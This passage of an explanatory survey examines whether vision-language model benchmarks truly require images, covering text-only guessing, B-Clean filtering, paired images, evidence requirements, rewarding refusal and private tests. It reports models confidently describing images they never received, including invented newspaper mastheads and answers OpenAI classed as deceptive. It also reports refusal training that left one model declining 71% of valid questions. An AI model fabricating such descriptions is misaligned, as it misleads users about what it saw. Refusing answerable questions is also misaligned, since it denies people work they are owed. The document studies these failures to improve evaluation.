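The prompts probably raised the scores without images, because they named the benchmark and told the model that it had to choose one answer, which discourages it from declining to answer. In a separate test, adding the benchmark's name to the prompt increased Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA without images. Asadi and colleagues think that models have learned the datasets' patterns from public training sets and leaked test questions.

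These results don't show what the models do when they have the image. A model that could answer from the text may still use the picture, just as the 2015 classifiers might have used it on some questions they could have guessed. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never use images or that all high scores are invalid, only that current tests often can't distinguish scores that depend on the images from scores that don't.

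### Telling the model that the image is missing

A common way to find questions that don't need the image is to remove the image and ask a model to guess. Asadi and colleagues tested whether this finds all such questions by giving GPT-5.1 the same questions under two conditions. In one, they left out the images without telling the model. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked it to make its best guess and give a reason.

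Accuracy was lower with the notice on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, it was lower with the notice in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. If the notice made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand tries.

Asadi and colleagues suggest that when the model answers as if there were an image, it uses hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when asked to guess. There are simpler possible explanations. A model may decline more often when it recognizes that the image is missing, as GPT-4o did in the medical stress tests, and a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The request for a reason also changes the task slightly. Whatever the cause, a benchmark maker who screens questions by asking a model to guess will miss some that the model can answer without the image.

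In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked inside open models for evidence of two mechanisms behind mirages. They argue that some mirages come from textual bias, where the model answers from the wording alone, and others from a "spurious image", where it forms internal content as if it had received a picture. Removing clues from the text would help with only the first kind.

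The researchers compared each model's responses with and without the image. If the answers matched and the wording was very similar, they labelled the response given with the image as mirage-like. If the model had said it couldn't answer when the image was missing, they labelled the response given with the image as not mirage-like. They reworded each question four times, looking for pairs with the same image and nearly the same question but different labels. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activations.

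On VQA-RAD, a simple linear probe of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was right for 72% of examples, and a probe that used the difference between the two members of a pair was right for 96%. On MedXpertQA, where the text reveals more about the answer, the figures were 57% and 76%. Ben-Levi and colleagues interpret the difference between benchmarks as a sign of two mechanisms, but they call this a hypothesis and leave causal tests to later work. The labels are also uncertain, because two matching answers may mean either that the model ignored the image or that the image confirmed what the text already suggested.

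### A text-only model that beat the radiologists

Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, the large set of chest X-ray questions. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so its original training data is unlikely to have included the questions.

On ReXVQA's private test, this model beat all the frontier models in the comparison and scored more than 10% above the radiologists' average. Its explanations also resembled the reference explanations.

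This repeats the question-only baseline of 2015 with a much stronger language model. The result is damaging for ReXVQA, because the best score on it doesn't require an X-ray. It is weaker evidence about the frontier models, because the small model could learn from 100,000 examples how the benchmark's questions and options relate to its answers. The radiologists had no such examples, and the frontier models were presumably not trained specifically for this test. The small model's success shows that the patterns exist, but not that the frontier models used them.

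### Why models don't decline, and whether newer ones do

Ahmed and colleagues trace the problem to training. A model learns by lowering its average penalty for giving low probability to the right answer. Compare the best possible model that uses the image $V$ with the best possible model that uses only the question $Q$. The text-only model's extra penalty is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

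where $H$ measures the uncertainty about the answer $A$, and $I$ is the information that the image adds once the question is known. Suppose that the image always settles a yes/no question. If the wording leaves the answer at 50–50, ignoring the image costs 0.69. If "yes" is right 90% of the time, it costs only 0.33. The more predictable a question is, the less the model gains from learning to use the picture. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so nothing in the training teaches a model to decline.

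Their experiments fit this account. They gave ten open models 1,000 questions, each with the right image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray) and an unrelated image. When given the three invalid images, the models answered as if the image supported the question 45% to 88% of the time, according to a judge that also received a description of the image. Training Qwen2.5-VL further on ordinary examples alone raised its rate on a smaller development set from 45% to 96%. Adding black and wrong images to the training, with a refusal as the target answer, lowered the rate to 6%, but the model also failed to answer 22% of questions with the right image, up from 2%.

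Larger models did better before any such training. The rate was 45% for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, 39% with 32 billion and 28% with 72 billion.

*Detect Before You Leap* (2026) tested 14 models, including two newer than those in the Stanford study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. When prompted to check the image first, the strongest models, including these two, detected most blank or unrelated images. Weaker models still produced mirages in roughly 33% to 75% of cases. Phi-3.5-Vision had a low mirage rate but only about 47% accuracy, because it labeled nearly every image unrelated. The strong models therefore seem able to detect a missing image but may not check unless asked.

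### Pictures that contradict the text

Besides removing the image, researchers can test whether a model uses it by choosing images that make the obvious answer wrong. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) does this with ViLP, a set of 300 questions with three images each. One image fits the expected answer, and the other two, made with image generators, contradict it. A misleading fact precedes each question. For example, one item states that flamingos often stand on one leg, then asks which pink animal in the picture is doing so in the water. Its three images show a flamingo, a pink tiger and a pink penguin.

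*Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* reports that a model given no visual content correctly answered 92.33% of the items with expected answers in the paper's benchmark. The benchmark's main score covers the 600 items with unexpected answers, on which people scored 98% and GPT-4o scored 66.17%. Asked which animal in the picture stores fat in its humps, GPT-4o and three other leading models answered "camel" for all three images, though one showed a horse and another a tiger.

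The text suggests the wrong answer on all 600 items, so GPT-4o must have used the picture for most of the 66% it got right. Its errors on the remaining third can come from misreading a strange picture as well as from guessing based on the text. When shown a twelve-sided moon, the models answered "octagonal" or "polygonal", which are wrong but clearly based on the image. ViLP counts these answers as errors too, so its score reflects both reliance on priors and poor perception.

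### How much of the picture a model needs

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted increasing shares of the image tokens, the vectors that represent the picture, before the tokens reached the language model. They began with POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. Deleting 75% of the tokens lowered the accuracy of two of the open models they tested by only about 3%.

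One of their headings is "Vision is not Needed", but their own results for complete removal contradict it. Here are the scores of the largest model they tested, Qwen3-VL with 32 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Whole image | 75% of the area blacked out | No image |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96 | 81 | 50 |
| A-OKVQA | 90 | 72 | 51 |
| MME | 92 | 81 | 54 |

Without an image, the model scored 50% on POPE, just above 50% on MME, and 51% on A-OKVQA. POPE and MME consist of yes/no questions, so those scores are at or near chance. A-OKVQA's questions have four options, so 51% is about double chance, although Lan and colleagues describe all three results as close to chance. A-OKVQA asks about outside knowledge, and the model can apply some of that knowledge to the options without the picture.

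Lan and colleagues point out that each token already contains some information about neighbouring parts of the image, so it is not very surprising that deleting tokens has only a small effect. A person could also often tell from a quarter of a photograph whether it shows a street with cars.

Their more revealing experiments blacked out the object in question. With only the object's shape blacked out, Qwen3-VL's 8-billion-parameter version still answered "yes" for 94% of the POPE photographs, down from 99%. The outline may explain some of this, since a black shape with fingers in a baseball player's hand still looks like a glove. Blacking out a whole rectangle around the object lowered the figure to 84%. On MME, the same two changes lowered it from 85% to 65% and 41% respectively, so the models relied on the object more there.

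Lan and colleagues then used an image editor to replace the object with something unrelated. The right answer was now "no", but the models said "yes" for between 27% and 63% of the photographs. The models apparently used the picture but inferred the object from its surroundings, without checking the part that the question was about. This resembles the counterexample rule that connected rackets with tennis.

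### Using the picture but not the question

Benchmark makers who try to remove text-only shortcuts can create another kind of shortcut. Madaan, Muhunthan and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Data Spectrum*, tested 23 benchmarks by swapping in an image from another item, a question from another item (keeping the original image and answer options), or both. They preferred swapping to blank images because a model may behave unpredictably with an input absent from its training data.

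Their main results combine the votes of three open models from 2024, and they repeated some of the tests on newer ones. These are the scores for Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Nothing swapped | Image swapped | Question swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 88 | 53 | 49 | 50 |
| GQA | 61 | 28 | 7 | 6 |
| MMBench (Chinese version) | 88 | 28 | 75 | 21 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32 | 16 | 14 | 6 |

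On POPE, the model needs both the image and the question. On GQA, it scores 22 points higher with the question alone than with neither input, which is the familiar language prior. On MMBench, it scores 75% with the wrong question, because usually only one option fits the picture. If the photograph shows two animals that help each other and the options are "competitive", "parasitic", "symbiotic" and "predatory", the model can choose "symbiotic" even when the question is replaced with one asking where a giraffe is.

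Only four of the 23 benchmarks depended on both the image and the text throughout: MME, POPE, V* and a set of questions about COCO photographs. Even in the COCO set, questions about relative position were partly answerable from the text. The benchmarks that allowed answers from the image alone included MMStar, MMMU-Pro and TextVQA, which were all designed to require the image. Madaan and colleagues conclude that efforts to prevent text-only answers often made image-only answers possible. Their experiment tested the finished benchmarks, so it shows that many of the newer ones have this weakness but not that those efforts caused it.

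An image-only shortcut is less worrying if the question is only whether a model uses the image, since the model still has to recognise what is in the picture. But the model can score highly without connecting the picture to the question. Madaan and colleagues also give a few examples from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the models was asked for the temperature of the air on a cold, rainy day, with the options "salty", "sour", "sweet" and "none". It chose "sour" to match the picture, stated full confidence, and called the question a distraction.

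MMMU-Pro has both weaknesses. The four models that Madaan and colleagues compared scored between 6% and 15% on it with both inputs swapped, so its chance level is probably well below the 25% implied by four options, which would put GPT-5.1's 47.9% without images even further above chance.

### Why the studies disagree about scores without images

Singla, Garg and colleagues reached a very different result from the Stanford team in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). They took 540 images from 21 benchmarks, including TextVQA, GQA and OK-VQA, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each. Three built on the original question, and Gemini wrote the fourth from the image alone. The models answered in free text, and a language model judged the answers. Six open models scored between 1% and 9% without the images, even on the original questions.

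| Study | Model | Test | Answer format | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asadi and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | MicroVQA | Five options | 61.5 | 43.8 |
| Lan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | POPE | Yes/no | 96 | 50 |
| Lan and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-32B | A-OKVQA | Four options | 90 | 51 |
| Singla and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | Original questions | Free text | 69.3 | 8.7 |

Much of the difference comes from the answer format. Multiple-choice options give a model something to guess from, and they often contain clues, as researchers found when they replaced the distractors in the medical tests. With free text, a model has to come up with the answer itself. The models also differ. Singla and colleagues ran the test without images only on small open models because of cost, and a frontier model with more knowledge could probably guess more of the answers. None of these studies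 ran the same frontier model on the same questions in both formats, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributes.

Singla and colleagues also found that every model did worse on the new questions than on the originals. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 69.3% to 42.0% on the questions written from the image alone, and Phi-4 Multimodal fell from 49.8% to 10.0%. They see this as a first sign that the models had relied on the original wording. But the models could hardly answer the original questions without the images either, so the wording alone can't have supplied many of those answers. The new questions were simply harder, and reviewers had to correct 43% of Gemini's reference answers for the hardest set.

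A newer model also scored low without images on a harder test. *An Exam for Active Observers*, published in July 2026, has 17 kinds of task that require looking at an image repeatedly, such as counting connected regions. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5, the best model, solved 9 of the 85 items with the images and 2 without them, while people averaged 96.1%. The model evidently could not guess many answers from the text, but it also failed most items with the images.

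How much images help also depends on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues measured this for five commercial models across ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. Images added 1.2 points to accuracy in one domain and 77.3 in another. At least one of the five models was right without the image on 46.1% of the questions, but this share rises with the number of models tested. If five models each guessed at random on a four-option question, at least one would be right 76% of the time.

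## How can a test be made to require the image?

To deal with questions that a model can answer without the picture, some benchmark makers remove those questions from an existing test, some change the picture and keep the question, and others change the scoring. Each method blocks some ways of guessing but not others.

| Remedy | What it controls | Main cost | What a model can still exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
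| Drop questions that models answer without the image | Guesses by the models that did the filtering | Most of the questions | Clues that only other models pick up |
| Train a text-only model on the test and drop what it can guess | Patterns in the wording and options | Nearly a third of the questions in the one full trial | Patterns that the filtering program missed |
| Ask each question about two pictures with different answers | Answers that ignore the picture | Finding or making the second picture | Irrelevant differences between the pictures |
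| Ask for evidence | Answers that nothing in the picture supports | Marking the right region or text for every question | Typical positions, or evidence found after the answer |
| Reward refusal when the image is missing | Confident answers about absent pictures | Refusals when the picture is fine | Signs that make a missing image easy to spot |
| Keep the questions private | Memorised questions | Outsiders cannot check for faults | Patterns shared with public questions |

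Before choosing a remedy, it helps to measure how much a test depends on the image, correcting for guessing. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on BLINK, a test of visual perception, and on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. Without images, the model kept 83% of its accuracy on BLINK and 85% on MathVerse. After the correction for guessing, it kept 27% and 66%. Most of the accuracy that remained on BLINK came from lucky guesses, while many MathVerse questions do seem to be answerable from the text alone.

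### Dropping what models answer without the image

B-Clean, which Asadi and colleagues proposed along with their study of mirages, cleans an existing benchmark for a chosen group of models:

1. Run each model on every question without the image, and without telling it that the image is missing.
2. Drop every question that at least one of the models got right.
3. As an optional extra, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the dropped ones, then drop whatever it gets right too.
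4. Test all the models, with the images, on the questions that are left.

They applied this, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models. It removed 77.0% of MicroVQA, 74.3% of MedXpertQA's image questions and 75.3% of MMMU-Pro. These are the scores with images before and after:

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, full | 1,042 | 61.5 | 63.5 | 68.8 |
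| MicroVQA, cleaned | 240 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA images, full | 2,000 | 65.5 | 65.9 | 77.8 |
| MedXpertQA images, cleaned | 514 | 41.1 | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro, full | 1,730 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 81.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, cleaned | 428 | 67.1 | 68.2 | 72.8 |

Lucky guesses account for much of the loss. Suppose that every question in a five-option test requires the image, and that three models guess at random without it. Each model misses a given question with probability 0.8, so all three miss it with probability $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$. B-Clean would then drop the other 49% of the questions, even though they all require the image. With ten models it would drop 89%.

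The published counts suggest that something like this happened on MicroVQA, which has five options per question. Without images, GPT-5.1 got 456 questions right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 468 and Gemini 3 Pro 335. The rule removed 77% of the questions, close to the 79% it would have removed if the models' successes had been unrelated to one another. If the text had plainly given away the answers to a certain group of questions, all three models should have got those right, and the overlap would have made the loss smaller. The models may also have known different things, which would spread their successes in the same way as luck. On MMMU-Pro the successes overlapped more, and the rule removed 75% of the questions instead of the 85% expected if they had been unrelated.

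A stricter rule would remove fewer questions by chance. If B-Clean dropped a question only when the same model answered it correctly in three separate runs with the options reshuffled, three random guessers would remove about 2% of the test instead of 49%.

The cleaned scores also depend on which models did the cleaning. A model in the group that ignored the image and repeated the answers it gave before seeing the image would score zero, because the rule removed every question on which those answers were right. A model from outside the group that ignored the image would score about 20% by guessing, and more if it used clues that the first three had missed. Asadi and colleagues therefore warn against treating the scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models outside the group. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing, perhaps because it often repeated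 a wrong answer it had given without the image.

On both MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first. Asadi and colleagues take this change as a sign that guessing had inflated the original rankings. The new order depends on about five questions in MMMU-Pro and ten in MedXpertQA, so it could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.1's loss of its eight-point lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on MMMU-Pro is more informative.

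### Training a guesser on the test itself

Testing a model without the image shows only which answers it can already guess. A test may also contain patterns that a model would learn if developers trained it on similar questions. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that designers should look for these patterns before releasing a benchmark.

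One procedure splits the test questions into five parts. It trains a language model on the text and answers of four parts, without images, and has it answer the fifth. It repeats this until every question has been answered by a model that did not train on it. The overall accuracy estimates how much of the test a model could solve from text alone. Each question also gets a guessability score, the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Lucky guesses barely distort this score, because a model guessing among five options gives the right one a probability of about 0.2.

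Brown and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only model, on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from text, before training | Accuracy from text, after training |
|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1 | 73.4 |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0 | 56.4 |
| MMMU | 34.9 | 43.5 |
| VideoMME | 35.3 | 41.7 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains, CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, generate their questions from templates. VSI-Bench asks about the number, size and position of objects in videos of rooms. More than half of its counting questions have an answer of three or less. In its questions about the order in which objects appear, a clock came fourth in all 50 correct answers that included one.

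A second version of the procedure replaces the language model with a random forest, a simpler program that learns from hand-made features such as the object in the question. It runs on an ordinary processor and shows which features predict the answer. For VSI-Bench's questions about object size, nearly all of the forest's predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object. The dishwashers in the dataset, for example, average 90 centimetres and vary little in size.

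Brown and colleagues pruned VSI-Bench by removing a small batch of the most guessable questions, retraining the random forest on the rest, and repeating. The retraining matters because removing questions changes the patterns among those left. The process cut the test by 31%, from 3,056 questions to 2,119. They then tested a 7-billion-parameter video model, LLaVA-Video, before and after training it on 10,000 questions of the same type.

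| Test and model | With video | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Full test, original model | 36.7 | 25.9 |
| Full test, after training | 57.1 | 44.7 |
| Pruned test, original model | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| Pruned test, after training | 48.7 | 32.0 |

Pruning widened the gap between the trained model's scores with video and from text alone from about 12 points to 17. The gap barely changed for the original model, which had not learned the patterns. On the full test, the text-only gain from training was 92% of the gain with video, so almost everything the model learned was guessing. On the pruned test, that figure was still 67%. The pruning probably missed some of the patterns because it relied on the random forest, which had solved only 43.5% of the full test from text, compared with the language model's 56.4%.

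Pruning also narrows what a benchmark covers. Brown and colleagues count even true knowledge, such as the usual height of a refrigerator (150 to 180 centimetres), as a shortcut if it makes the picture unnecessary. A test without such questions detects guessing better but gives no credit to a model that can measure an ordinary refrigerator. Because the procedure examines only text, it can't detect questions that a model can answer from the picture while ignoring the question.

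### One question, two pictures

Instead of removing guessable questions, designers can ask each one about two pictures with different right answers, as Goyal and colleagues did for VQA v2. Pair accuracy gives credit only when both answers are right:

$$\text{pair accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\, C_{j,b}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs. $C_{j,a}$ is 1 if the model is right about the first picture of pair $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_{j,b}$ is the same for the second picture.

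A test can require the image by asking the same question about two images with different correct answers, and giving credit only when the model gets both right. A model that ignores the images and always gives its most probable answer will answer both the same way, so it gets at least one wrong. Its pair accuracy is therefore zero, however well it knows the usual answers.

Suppose a model ignores the picture and answers "yes" at random with probability $p$. It gets the "yes" picture right with probability $p$ and the "no" picture right with probability $1-p$, so its average score on single pictures is 50% for any value of $p$. It gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 25% when $p$ is one half and zero if it always says "yes". With four options, uniform guessing gets both right one time in sixteen.

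Giving credit only when both answers in a pair are correct also lowers the scores of systems that use the image. A system that answers correctly for 80% of single pictures would get 64% of the pairs if its errors were unrelated. Pair scores therefore need a human score on the same pairs for comparison.

Ye and colleagues show that the two kinds of score can move in opposite directions. They built 600 pairs of plots, each with one question asking for the coordinate of a labelled point that is in a different place in each plot. They then trained the small Qwen2.5-VL model for 400 steps on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, rewarding correct answers. In two separate runs, accuracy on Geometry3K rose from 17.5% to 43.6% and 45.3%, while accuracy on the pairs fell from 45.5% to 40.7% and 41.3%. The gain on Geometry3K was therefore a misleading measure of how well the model reads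 diagrams.

In a shorter experiment, the model trained for 100 steps with a grey rectangle in place of every diagram. When tested on Geometry3K with the real diagrams, it improved about half as much as it did after training with the real ones, so much of the improvement evidently did not come from learning to read diagrams.

Pair scoring also has weaknesses, because a model can exploit any difference between the two pictures. If editing software left a faint trace in one picture of each pair, and the answer for that picture was always "no", a model could learn to answer by detecting the trace. Ye and colleagues therefore checked that simple classifiers could not tell the two versions of a plot apart, and that a caption written without knowledge of the question was not enough to answer it. They also included pairs in which the picture changes but the answer stays the same. These pairs catch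 a model that has learned to change its answer whenever the picture changes, a habit encouraged by the reward used to train the medical model CORAL.

A model may also use the picture and ignore the question, as happened on MMBench, where often only one option fits the photograph. One solution is to ask the same two questions about each of two pictures and require all four answers to be right. If the correct answer changes with both the picture and the question, a model that ignores either one must fail, and random guessing on yes/no questions succeeds one time in sixteen.

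The main difficulty is getting a second picture that changes the answer. A program can redraw a plot, but Goyal and colleagues could not find a suitable second photograph for every question, and a model can still guess the answers to unpaired questions without using the image. For medical pairs, an expert must confirm that the new scan shows the other disease.

### Asking for evidence

A test can also require a model to support its answer by marking a region of the picture or quoting the text it read. A free-form explanation is not enough, because a model can invent one without seeing the picture. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the language of a newspaper in a picture they had not supplied. It answered Spanish and cited the mastheads "El Financiero" and "El País". On a lower reasoning setting, the same model answered Chinese and quoted Chinese phrases.

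The evidence must therefore be something a program or person can check against the picture. Quoted text is fairly easy to check, because the words are either in the picture or not. For regions, the usual measure is the area shared by the model's box and the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. A low threshold is easy to pass. If an object fills 60% of a photograph, for example, a box around the whole photograph scores 0.6. In medical images, organs are in roughly the same place in every patient, so a model could mark the heart on a chest X-ray without examining the image.

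A model that gives the correct evidence may not have used it to answer. It could guess "stop" from the question and then find the sign. Ben-Levi and colleagues point out that the output alone can't show whether a model used a picture it was given. Asking for evidence on paired images makes the test stronger, because the region the model marks has to move when the object does. However, someone has to mark the right region or text for every question.

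### Rewarding refusal

Unlike the tests described so far, another kind leaves out the picture or supplies the wrong one, and gives credit for reporting the problem. Ordinary multiple-choice scoring rewards guessing instead. If each wrong answer on a five-option question loses a quarter of a mark, random guessing earns $0.2 - 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0$ on average. But a model that can rule out two options from the wording still gains about 0.17 marks per question by guessing among the other three.

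Developers can also train models to refuse questions they cannot answer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks it could not complete, including questions with missing images, and rewarded it for responding that it could not complete them. When OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts, it classed 9% of GPT-5's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for the older model o3. But GPT-5 was still among the models that described non-existent images in the Stanford tests, so success on one refusal test may not carry over to another.

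The result can also change between model versions. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rate of about 34% for GPT-5.1 on the chart questions. GPT-5.2 reached 88.8% when the prompt had strict output rules, such as printing only an integer, and 54% when the rules were looser. OpenAI's explanation is that the model prioritized following the instructions over declining. That explains part of the rise, but 54% is still well above GPT-5.1's rate under the same loose rules. A refusal test should include prompts that leave no obvious room for a refusal, because software often sends such prompts.

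The choice of invalid images also matters. Ahmed and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on ordinary examples plus black images with a refusal as the target answer. The model then declined every black image in their development set, but it treated the image as correct for 92% of the questions with a wrong image. A benchmark that tested refusal only with blank images would have given it a perfect score for refusal. After training on wrong images too, the model still treated 17% of wrong images as correct when they were of the same kind as the right one, such as another patient's X-ray. Responses to these images are also harder for people to judge. Two annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to such images, but only 13 of 140 responses to blank ones.

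A benchmark also has to count how often a model refuses questions that the image does support. Ahmed and colleagues had the untrained model first decide whether the image supported the question. That cut unsupported answers to 0.8%, but the model refused 71% of the questions with the right image. Two training runs of another model, InternVL3, differed only in their random starting point. One gave unsupported answers for 13.5% of the invalid images and refused 6% of valid questions, while the other gave unsupported answers for 2.9% and refused 44%.

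Detecting that an image is missing is also a different skill from interpreting one. A program that only counted attachments could correctly refuse every question with a missing image, but it could not answer questions about the images it did receive.

### Keeping the test private

Asadi and colleagues call for private or regularly updated benchmarks, because new models may have trained on any questions already published.

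Their own chest X-ray experiment shows the limits of keeping a test private. The text-only model ranked first on ReXVQA's private test after training on public questions produced by the same process. Keeping the test private prevents a model from memorising its questions, but the model can still learn patterns that the public and private questions share. The makers of a private test could run Brown and colleagues' procedure on it before use, or avoid publishing training questions from the same source.

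Keeping test questions secret also makes their faults harder to find. Outsiders could read the VQA v2 questions, and so discovered that most of a sample were ambiguous or badly posed. Testing a commercial model usually involves sending the questions to the company's servers, so they stay private only if the company does not keep them for training.

Replacing the questions regularly avoids some of this, and language models make it easy, but the answers need checking. Singla and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write sets of questions. Reviewers changed the most reference answers, 43%, in the set written from the images alone, compared with 12% for two sets written with help from the original questions. Asadi and colleagues found that language models also leave hidden patterns in the questions they write, so new sets still need to be tested for whether a model can guess the answers without the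 image.
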